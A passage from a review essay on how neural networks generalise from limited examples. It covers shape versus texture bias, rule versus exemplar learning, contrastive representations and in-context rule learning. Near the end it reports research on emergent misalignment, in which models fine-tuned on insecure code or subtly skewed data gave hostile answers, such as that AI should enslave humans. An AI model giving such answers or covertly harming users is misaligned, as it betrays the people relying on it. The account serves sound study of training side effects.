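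The score can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. This is a practical problem because many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet categories, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People also agreed poorly on the textures, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

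### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measuring how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. They smoothed away fine patterns with a filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

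The figures below give accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (pictures and text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

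Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while disrupting local shape reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training made the same network much less dependent on local shape.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a network adds up points for each category, and in a photograph of a cat, the shape gives "cat" 2 points and the texture gives it 3. If a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2 every time, so the shape bias is zero. But removing the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat still leaves "cat" ahead by 2 to 0, so accuracy doesn't fall. Texture therefore decides the answer whenever the two cues conflict, even though the network can recognise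 a cat without it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction between the cue that wins a conflict and the cue that ordinary recognition depends on.

When one cue can take the place of another, a suppression test can miss a cue that the network uses. In this example, removing the shape would not lower the network's accuracy either, since texture alone gives "cat" 3 points.

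Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues included any region with the same statistics throughout, even if it contains small shapes, as in a picture filled with bottles. Burgert and colleagues counted small outlines as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies more than people do on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when large pieces of the picture were rearranged, but only 27.6% when the pieces were smaller.

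As with silhouettes, some of the lost accuracy may come from unfamiliarity, because shuffled pictures have artificial edges that no training photograph has. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that some training methods distort pictures in similar ways, which may make networks trained with them look less dependent on shape than they are.

Kim and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a third test. They made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures in 20 categories and recorded where the right category came in the network's full ranking. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. By this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost even, while the conflict test gave 0.77 for the same network. The new pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but the test isn't neutral, because Kim and colleagues chose categories that either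 shape or texture identifies well and judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for known training methods.

The claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture is too general. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same way on five medical and five satellite datasets. The medical networks depended more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite networks depended more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas. Shape is not always the better cue either. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) found that a network modified to favour shape gained 3.1 points on sketches but lost 26.5 on dog breeds, though they still treat texture bias as well established.

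### Rules and exemplars

Networks that prefer the same feature can still combine features differently. A *rule-based* learner uses as few features as it needs to separate the categories, while an *exemplar-based* learner compares a new case with its training examples on all their features. Psychologists have found that people do both. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts the psychologists' experiments for machines.

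Suppose colour decides whether an object is a "dax" or a "fep", and shape is irrelevant. After training, the learner has to classify a green circle. What it should say depends on which objects it has seen:

| Condition | Training objects | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
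| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

In the first condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer reveals which of them the learner prefers. In the last, feps come in both shapes, which tells a rule learner that shape does not matter. An exemplar learner is still undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The measure of exemplar bias is therefore

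accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure.

It is zero for a pure rule learner.

Dasgupta and colleagues applied this to film reviews, training a network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Suppose the test reviews are all positive and contain that word. In the zero-shot condition, no training review contained "film", and the network got 84% of the test reviews right. In the partial-exposure condition, half of the negative training reviews contained it, but no positive ones did. Accuracy fell to 30.1%, giving an exemplar bias of 0.54, although the intended concept still fitted the labels.

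Much of that drop could have come from a preference for the word, which was much easier to learn than the tone of a review. The network scored only 19.7% in the cue-conflict condition. To address this, Dasgupta and colleagues tested several pairs of features in photographs of celebrities. Partial exposure still lowered accuracy when neither feature was easier to learn.

Another explanation is that partial exposure creates a spurious correlation (0.58) between the two features, which the network learns. A control training set had the same correlation, but the irrelevant feature appeared in 82.5% of one category and 25% of the other, instead of 50% and 0%. Accuracy on the test combination was then close to the zero-shot level, so the strength of a correlation cannot by itself predict how a network will extend a category.

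However, this control does not fully isolate exemplar bias. The 25% are examples of the same combination that the test uses, so the network no longer has to generalise to a combination it has never seen. The review experiment also has a complication, because a network that misjudges the tone of some reviews makes fewer training errors if it also uses a word that appears only in negative ones. A learner that merely minimised its errors would therefore use that word too.

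The results still have a practical use, because leaving out some training examples can improve accuracy on a rare group. Blond men are rare in the celebrity photographs. A small network trained to recognise men classified 60.2% of blond men correctly after training on the other three combinations of sex and hair colour. When the researchers left out blond women as well, the figure rose to 75.1%. Other networks may behave differently. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), small transformers behaved as pure rule learners on the partial-exposure test when the examples came from their training data.

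### What behavioural tests can establish

A behavioural test is most informative when it is clear exactly which concepts it must distinguish. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all one million training strings. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second.

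All the networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings like ")(", which have as many opening brackets as closing ones but in the wrong order. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, so they could not have learned the nesting rule. Another group rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. Depth, the random seed and other training settings all influenced which rule a network learned.

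The researchers had not planned for a third group of networks, which accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. These networks could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative ones wrong. They had learned a correct rule for familiar strings and a crude one for the rest. A test designed only to distinguish counting from nesting could easily have missed this.

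If a network gives the wrong answer to even one distinguishing input, it has not learned the intended concept exactly. If it is right on all of 1,000 distinguishing inputs drawn at random from some source, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs from that source is below about 0.3%. To conclude that the network nests brackets correctly on every input, the tester also has to assume that it follows some reasonably simple rule. Like the learner, the tester then relies on a bias to generalize from a finite set of answers.

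Looking inside a network can provide evidence of what it has learned that its answers don't. Li and colleagues examined *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each position in the input. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, even on ordinary strings. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings, so the researchers could partly predict a network's behaviour before testing it. But when they forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, some of these networks followed the nesting rule more closely, which showed that their heads had been hindering them from following it.

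## What categories form before any labels are given?

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned its features and its categories together, from labels. Many image classifiers now learn in two stages. A large network first trains on unlabelled pictures, and a much simpler classifier then learns from a few labelled ones. By the second stage, the network already treats some pictures as similar and others as different, which strongly affects which of the concepts that fit the labelled examples the classifier learns.

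A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, where inputs that the network treats alike lie close together.

### Contrastive learning

*Contrastive learning* is a kind of self-supervised learning in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The training program takes an unlabelled picture and alters it twice at random, for example by cropping it, changing its colours or blurring it. This gives two copies, *x* and *x*⁺. The program also takes altered copies of *M* other pictures, *x*₁⁻ to *x*_M⁻. The network *f* turns each copy into a list of numbers, scaled to have length 1, and training lowers the loss

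−log [ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)) / Σᵢ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*ᵢ⁻)) ].

The product *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺) measures similarity. It is 1 when the two representations are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A larger numerator means the two copies of one picture are closer together, and a smaller denominator means the other pictures are further away. With three other pictures and all representations at right angles, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the two matching copies then move to the same point and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 0.10. The denominator is necessary because a network trained only to bring copies together could give every picture the same representation.

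In the second stage, developers usually freeze the network and train a *linear classifier* on its representations. This classifier has a list of weights *w*_k for each category and chooses the category for which *w*_k·*f*(*x*) is largest. Its boundaries are flat, so it works well only if the network has already put the categories in different regions.

### How pictures of one category become linked

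The loss makes no use of categories, so it pushes two photographs of different cars apart just as it pushes a car away from a pen. Yet pictures of cars tend to end up together. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the overlap between altered copies of different photographs. Crops of two different cars may each show little more than a tyre, and the network gives these crops nearly the same representation because they look nearly the same. It also has to keep each crop close to other crops of the same photograph, so the two cars move together. A third car may share no similar crop with the first but share one with the second, which links all three. Crops of cars rarely look like crops of pens, so few such links connect the two categories.

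To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues draw a link between two pictures whenever some alteration of one gives the same result as some alteration of the other. If links connect all the pictures within each category, directly or through other pictures, then

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss + 2*Dε* + 4√*α* + *e*/√*M*.

Both losses are on the same scale, and the classifier uses the average representation of each category as its weights. *D* is the radius of the most spread-out category, counted in links, and *ε* is the largest distance between two copies of one picture. *α* is the chance that two copies of one picture belong to different categories, and *e* is 2.718. The bound is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting accuracy, because even an *α* of 1% makes the third term 0.4, which is large for a loss that always lies between −2 and 2.

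A low contrastive loss is not enough without the links. Zhang and colleagues describe a network that gives all copies of a picture the same representation but scatters the representations of different pictures at random. Its loss is as low as possible, but a classifier trained on its representations does no better than guessing.

They also varied the cropping on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They counted two pictures as linked if some of their altered copies were similar enough according to another trained network. This only estimates the links, since nobody can try every possible alteration. When each crop kept at least 99% of the picture, most pictures had no links and a linear classifier scored 25%. When crops kept anywhere from 8% to 100%, the score was 75%, and 96.4% of the links joined pictures of the same category. When crops kept only 1% to 3%, the score fell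 to 29%, and 87.6% of the links joined different categories, close to the 90% expected from linking pictures at random.

### A loss that uses labels

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared the contrastive loss with a version that uses labels. The second version pushes two pictures apart only if they belong to different categories. The ordinary loss also pushes apart pictures of the same category, but with *C* categories of equal size, only about one in *C* of the other pictures belongs to the same category. They proved that, for any network, the ordinary loss exceeds the label-aware one by at most

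log(1 + *e*²/(*C* − 1)).

This comes to 0.60 for 10 categories, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000.

The result does not explain why the clusters match human categories, because it holds for every way of dividing the same pictures into *C* equal groups. Even if someone assigned the pictures to 1,000 equal groups at random, the two losses would differ by at most 0.007. A network cannot cluster its pictures by all of these groupings at once, so something else must lead it to the human one. The most likely explanation is the overlap between altered copies. Luthra and colleagues also caution that two losses can be close in value without leading to similar representations.

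In their experiments the representations did differ. The figures below are the accuracies of linear classifiers trained on 100 labelled pictures per category.

| Loss used to train the network | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | mini-ImageNet (100 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 86.3% | 61.7% | 72.9% |
| Label-aware loss | 95.6% | 73.7% | 81.3% |

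The network trained without labels did well but stayed 8 to 12 points behind the one trained with labels. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although by the theorem the losses should be much closer together when there are more categories.

Luthra and colleagues also studied why a few labels are enough for such a representation. Suppose the pictures of each of two categories form a wide, thin sheet, and the sheets lie parallel to each other. The pictures within a category may be far apart, but a classifier can still separate the sheets easily because they are thin in the direction that matters. With *k* categories and *m* labelled examples of each, where *m* is at least 10, the expected error is at most

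(*k* − 1) × (14*V*′ + 28.5*V*/*m*).

*V* is the overall spread of the categories and *V*′ is their spread along the line between two category centres, both relative to the squared distance between the centres. More labels reduce only the formula's second term. Contrastive training lowered *V* modestly but cut *V*′ by about a factor of ten. The formula gives only a weak guarantee. With 500 labels for each of two categories, even an improved version guaranteed only that the classifier's error would be below 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

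### Alterations as an inductive bias

By choosing the alterations, people choose which differences the network should ignore. Suppose a collection contains red and green apples, and the training program changes colours at random. An altered copy of a red apple may then look just like a copy of a green one, so the network's representations of the two kinds tend to merge. If the program only crops the pictures, colour remains a good way to tell which crops belong together, so training favours keeping red and green apples apart. A program that counts fruit can ignore colour, but one that sorts apples by variety may need it.

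Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, derived a bound that expresses this dependence. Given *n* labels, the expected error on the rest of a fixed collection is at most

*B*/*n* + *R*.

*B* grows with the number of separate groups that the links form, as long as no group is much smaller than the rest. *R* measures how often alterations link pictures with different labels. Changing colours adds little to *R* if the labels are "apple" and "pear" but a great deal if they are "red apple" and "green apple", so it suits the first set of labels and not the second. *R* is not a hard limit on accuracy, since in a controlled test by Oberman, classification errors kept falling as the number of labels grew, even when some links crossed between categories.

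Zhang and colleagues tried six common alterations one at a time on CIFAR-10 and found that cropping and changing colours gave the best representations. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained a network many times to find out which kinds of pair matter. They used DINO, a family of methods in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. They compared representations of small patches to test whether the network could find the same part on two different objects, such as the ear on two cats.

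| What the network learned to match | Parts found correctly |
|---|---|
| Two different crops of one picture | 31.2% |
| One crop with its colours and similar properties altered | 20.1% |
| Crops of two different pictures from the same category | 7.3% |

Pairing different pictures of cats almost destroyed the network's ability to match parts. This is surprising, because such pairs might seem the best way to teach a network about cats. When Sunagad and colleagues added eight small crops to the two large ones, classification accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.1%, but part matching hardly improved. Fixed crops covering about 40% of the picture were best for classification, while part matching worked best with crops covering 60% to 72%.

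The two copies can also come from an instrument. Geologists identify rocks by looking at thin slices under a microscope, first in polarised light and then through a second polarising filter, which changes the colours. *Cross-polarization pairing* trains a network to match the two images of the same spot. The resulting representation recognised new rock types with 89.3% accuracy from one labelled example of each, according to *Cross-polarization pairing for label-free few-shot thin-section classification* (2026). A network trained with labels for 78 other rock types scored 88.9%, and one trained on everyday photographs 85.0%.

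### What remains for the labels to do

A good representation greatly reduces the number of concepts a learner has to choose between once it gets labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 pictures yes or no. If the pictures form ten clusters, and the learner assumes that every picture in a cluster has the same label, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways remain. One label from each cluster is then enough to label all 1,000 pictures. If the clusters are the same size and someone picks pictures to label at random, it takes about 29 labels on average to reach all ten. The learner no longer needs labels to find the boundaries, only to find out which clusters belong to the category. However, a few labels cannot correct a cluster that mixes two categories.

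*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a small example of how much unlabelled data contribute. The two categories were intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, and the classifier always had 15 labelled points. An ordinary supervised method reached about 70% accuracy. Self-supervised training on up to 1,000 unlabelled points produced a representation in which the discs were almost separate, and accuracy rose with the number of unlabelled points.

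Clusters formed without labels can match human categories closely. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, grouped pictures by their representations in DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on 142 million images. Their clusters agreed with the human categories for 99.3% of pictures on CIFAR-10, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.4% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. However, they gave the program the number of categories in advance. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports that, without being given this number, the newer DINOv3 produced close to as many clusters as there were species in sets of 5 to 30 birds or mammals.

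With some labels, the results are often close to those of full supervision. Oberman notes that by 2020 SimCLRv2 could reach 80.9% on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that when the linear classifier is trained on all the ImageNet labels, accuracy is comparable to that of networks trained on labels or captions throughout.

A learner with few labels does badly when its representation does not separate the categories in question. *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) tested recognition of 1,000 wine labels from one example of each. A self-supervised DINO network scored 34.1%, compared with 94.7% for SigLIP 2, which had learned from captioned pictures. The DINO network was also smaller, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap. Captions plausibly taught SigLIP 2 to notice printed names, which matter little when matching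 two crops of the same picture, as DINO is trained to do.

Medical images can be harder still. *Reliability-Aware Benchmarking of Self-Supervised Learning in Histopathology Under 1-10% Label Regimes* (2026) tested networks on tissue images using 1% to 10% of the labels. On prostate tissue, a small network sometimes ranked the images barely better than chance, and its results varied widely between runs. The labels were part of the problem, because each described a whole slide while the network received small tiles, many of which probably lacked the tissue that had determined the label.

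### Categories in text

A text model trains by predicting a hidden word or the next word, so it needs no altered copies. In "she poured the ___ into a cup", the gap could contain "tea", "coffee" or "milk". Because these words occur in similar surroundings, a network can predict text well by giving them similar representations. The surroundings link the words much as a shared view of a tyre links two cars.

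Training a network to predict text also leads it to distinguish some things. A network can better predict the word after "overall, the film was" at the end of a review if it represents whether the reviewer liked the film. If someone later labels a few reviews as positive or negative, the labels name a distinction that the network already makes. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2021 analysis by Saunshi and colleagues that treats text classification as sentence completion in this way. A distinction that doesn't affect the surrounding words doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't push the network to learn it.

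### Traces of the camera

Representations can also group pictures by properties that people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 *encoders*, networks that turn pictures into representations for other programs to use. They trained linear classifiers on these representations to identify how someone had processed each picture and which camera had taken it. For the camera tests, they covered 95% of each picture so that the classifiers could learn little from its subject. Guessing among nine camera makers would be right 11% of the time. Every classifier that used an encoder trained on pictures and captions was right more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%.

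These traces can cause errors in retrieval and classification. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph and had it find the other photograph of the same thing in a collection. One encoder was almost always right when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but was right less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the first photograph. Using an encoder to classify a picture by its nearest labelled neighbours also produced more mistakes when pictures from the wrong categories shared the picture's compression level and those from the right category did not.

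In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the training data. Photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, for example, so traces of the lens help predict the caption. To test whether such correlations were the cause, the researchers compressed the ImageNet pictures in 22 ways and tied each category to one of them with varying strength. When there was no tie, a network's representation revealed almost nothing about the compression. It revealed more as the tie grew stronger, and once the tie was strong, the network became worse at classifying ordinary pictures. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, neither of which the researchers had tied to a category.

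Self-supervised networks such as DINO are less sensitive to these traces because they do not learn from labels or captions. They can still pick up the traces, because two copies of a picture come from the same camera and its traces can help the network match them. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting them to greyscale during training greatly reduced the traces. These alterations also raised a supervised network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. But changing colours also makes a network merge red and green apples, so it may remove information that someone needs.

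### Data and scale in vision-language models

In a *vision-language model* such as CLIP, a picture's caption takes the place of the second altered copy. The model's categories therefore depend on what people write about pictures. The model can classify a picture without labelled examples by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a sports car" and choosing the closest.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two sets of pictures with shortcuts. One was the set of celebrity faces, in which hair colour is correlated with sex. The other, UrbanCars, is built like Waterbirds but has two shortcuts, the background (city or country) and an object next to the car, such as a traffic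 light or a cow. The table gives the rank correlations of the models' scores with their size and with the amount of training data.

| | ImageNet | Celebrity faces, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicted ordinary accuracy well but barely predicted performance on UrbanCars, while the amount of data remained a moderately useful predictor. When models differed only in size, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But the larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the effect of size there looks inconsistent rather than harmful.

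One possible reason is that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context agrees with the category. In UrbanCars pictures where the background and the object both matched the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. It fell to 0.16 in pictures where both matched the wrong category. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.53 and 0.54.

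Sarridis and colleagues also credit *curation*, the selection of better pictures and captions. Models trained on one curated set of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a set of similar size that they class as unfiltered. They attribute the whole gap to curation, which goes too far because the two averages cover different model designs. Two other training sets of a billion examples each, one filtered and one not, both averaged 62.0%. When the design was held fixed, models trained on larger and curated sets tended to do better, so curation probably helps, though by less than the largest gap suggests.

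## How do language models extend a pattern from a few examples?

A language model has already trained on a very large amount of text before anyone gives it examples of a new task. People can put the examples in the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers, which leaves its weights unchanged. They can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. Many rules fit the examples in both cases, and the model's earlier training strongly affects which rule it applies.

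### Examples in a prompt

Suppose a prompt labels the string 11010 as 1 and 00101 as 0. "Copy the first bit" fits both labels, and so does "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits". The two rules give different labels for 10100, because its first bit is 1 but its second, fourth and fifth bits are all 0.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Occam's Razor*) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. The examples in each prompt fitted both the first-bit rule and the majority rule, but the rules disagreed on the final string. Over 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more often with the majority.

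This is weaker evidence of a preference for simple rules than it seems. The simple rule always used the first bit, so GPT-4 may have been biased towards the start of the string. In the prompts meant to teach the majority rule, the majority differed from the first bit in every example and in the final string. The rule "give the opposite of the first bit" therefore also fitted every label and gave the same final answer.

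Deora and colleagues provide better evidence, because they trained small transformers from scratch and so controlled every task the networks were trained on. The networks learned to predict the next symbol in random sequences. In half of the sequences, each symbol's probability depended only on the symbol before it (order 1), and in the other half on the previous three (order 3). Every order-1 sequence also fits an order-3 rule in which the two older symbols make no difference. Yet when a network received a new order-1 sequence, it based its prediction on how often each symbol had followed the latest one, and did not use the older two. On order-3 sequences it used all three.

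Deora and colleagues found the same preference with weighted sums. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 numbers, but in half of the tasks only the first ten affected the label. After 15 examples, a sum that uses ten numbers and a sum that uses all 20 can both fit perfectly. When the task used only ten, the network's predictions were much closer to those of the simpler sum. They explain this with the Bayesian razor described earlier, under which a more flexible rule spreads its probability over more possible data. With three symbols, for example, an order-1 rule has 6 adjustable probabilities and an order-3 rule has 54.

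This preference depended on the networks' training data. A network trained only on order-3 sequences still used order-3 counts when given an order-1 sequence. Another, trained on orders 1 and 3, used order-3 counts on order-4 sequences, which were absent from its training data. Training had in effect fixed both the rules these networks could apply from a prompt and which of those rules they tended to use.

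### Applying a rule and stating it

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested how well asking a language model reveals which rule it has learned, using 48 artificial concepts. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A concept might be "attribute 1 is medium or high, and attribute 5 is low or medium". Some concepts required every condition to hold, some required at least one, and some required a minimum number. The prompt specified which of these forms the rule took and included 100 or 200 labelled examples, half of them positive.

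A wrong answer would mean little if several rules fitted the examples, so Liu and colleagues listed every rule of the right form, with any number of attributes, and removed those that disagreed with an example. The remaining rules form what Mitchell defined as the version space. With 100 examples, only the intended concept remained in 47 of the 48 cases, and with 200 it was the only one left in all 48. This result depends on the restriction to one form of rule. If any concept were allowed, 100 labels would leave at least 2^2,087 concepts that fit, because seven attributes with three values each give 2,187 possible inputs.

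They then asked four open models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, to label new cases directly and, separately, to state the rule. They applied each stated rule to the same kind of cases. Guessing would score 50%.

| Form of rule | Accuracy of direct answers | Accuracy of the stated rule | Average number of attributes in the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 |
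| At least one holds | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 |
| At least *m* hold | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 |

No intended rule used more than four attributes, but the models listed nearly all the attributes in their stated rules, which probably explains why those rules did so badly. A rule that accepts an input if at least one of seven attributes has a particular value would accept about 94% of all inputs, so it would get only about half of a balanced test right.

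Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer case by case. Of the cases a model labelled correctly without its stated rule, the rule got 32% to 39% wrong. Difficulty in following rules cannot explain this, because the models did much better when the prompt gave them the correct rule. The models were also easy to mislead. In one test, the prompt gave the right attributes and values but added one wrong value to each attribute. Although the labelled examples contradicted the wrong values, the share of correctly stated rules fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the twelfth it was already zero.

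Fine-tuning a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, showed that the reverse mismatch between applying a rule and stating it can also occur. These figures are for rules that require at least *m* conditions.

| Fine-tuning | Correct labels for new cases | Correct statements of the whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| On stating rules | 50% | 96% |
| On stating rules and labelling cases | 98% | 97% |

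After training only on statements, the model nearly always gave the right rule but labelled new cases no better than chance. Training on both tasks closed the gap, and the improvement extended to the two forms of rule left out of training. The four larger models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well state such rules better. But the concept a system has learned is the one it applies, and its description of the rule is a separate output that needs checking against its answers.

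Even the direct answers were wrong in at least one case in six, so the models had not learned the intended concepts exactly. They may have compared each new case with similar examples, as an exemplar learner would. They could then label new cases fairly well without having a short rule to state.

### Old bird names

Fine-tuning a model on examples about one subject can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name birds. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes each example as a request for a bird species, answered with one of 208 American names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that nobody uses any more, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The fine-tuned model took on a 19th-century *persona*, answering unrelated questions as if it were living in that century.

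At least three concepts fit the training examples: "use obsolete names for birds", "answer from Audubon's book" and "answer as someone would have in 1838". Asking "What year is it?" would help distinguish them, but the training set contained nothing like that question.

The model's earlier training probably led it to the third concept. Obsolete bird names occur mostly in old books, next to old spellings and old opinions, so a network that predicts text well will tend to represent all of these together. A model in which those links are weaker should then show a weaker effect, and Betley's group did find a much weaker one in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on 600 examples of the old names, and at most 10% of their answers to general questions showed the persona. With 5,000 examples the figure was at most 4.9%, as it was for models trained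 on the book's names that are still in use.

A similar error occurred in the ordinary development of Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts taught the model who had made it. The model then sometimes answered that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. The 220 prompts fit both "Ai2 made this model" and "Ai2 made whichever model the question is about".

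### From insecure code to harmful advice

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. But it also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

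Several controls helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which went along with such requests but did not volunteer harm elsewhere. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. "Do what the user wants" fits the flawed answers only if the user asked for flaws, and otherwise "harm the user" fits better.

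Training on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues report that other groups found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. They also trained models on lists of numbers that a model had written under an instruction to be evil, with the instruction removed afterwards. The lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911, and the trained models gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions in the same format as the training data. The insecure-code model likewise gave misaligned answers more often when it had to answer in the form of code. So the learned concept was broader than the training task, but it still depended on features of the training examples.

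Language models can pick up a broad ideology even from factually defensible examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models trained on small datasets of this kind, covering economics, musical taste, finance and workplace policy. The models extended an ideology to subjects absent from the data, and some endorsed racial pseudoscience or violent revolution.

People find these effects hard to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict how training on each of 64 datasets would change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Most of these datasets came from a search for effects that readers would not expect, so people would probably do better on ordinary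 data. But ordinary data can also have surprising effects. Ye and colleagues mention that a set of business examples used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model less honest.

### Why training misses the narrow concept

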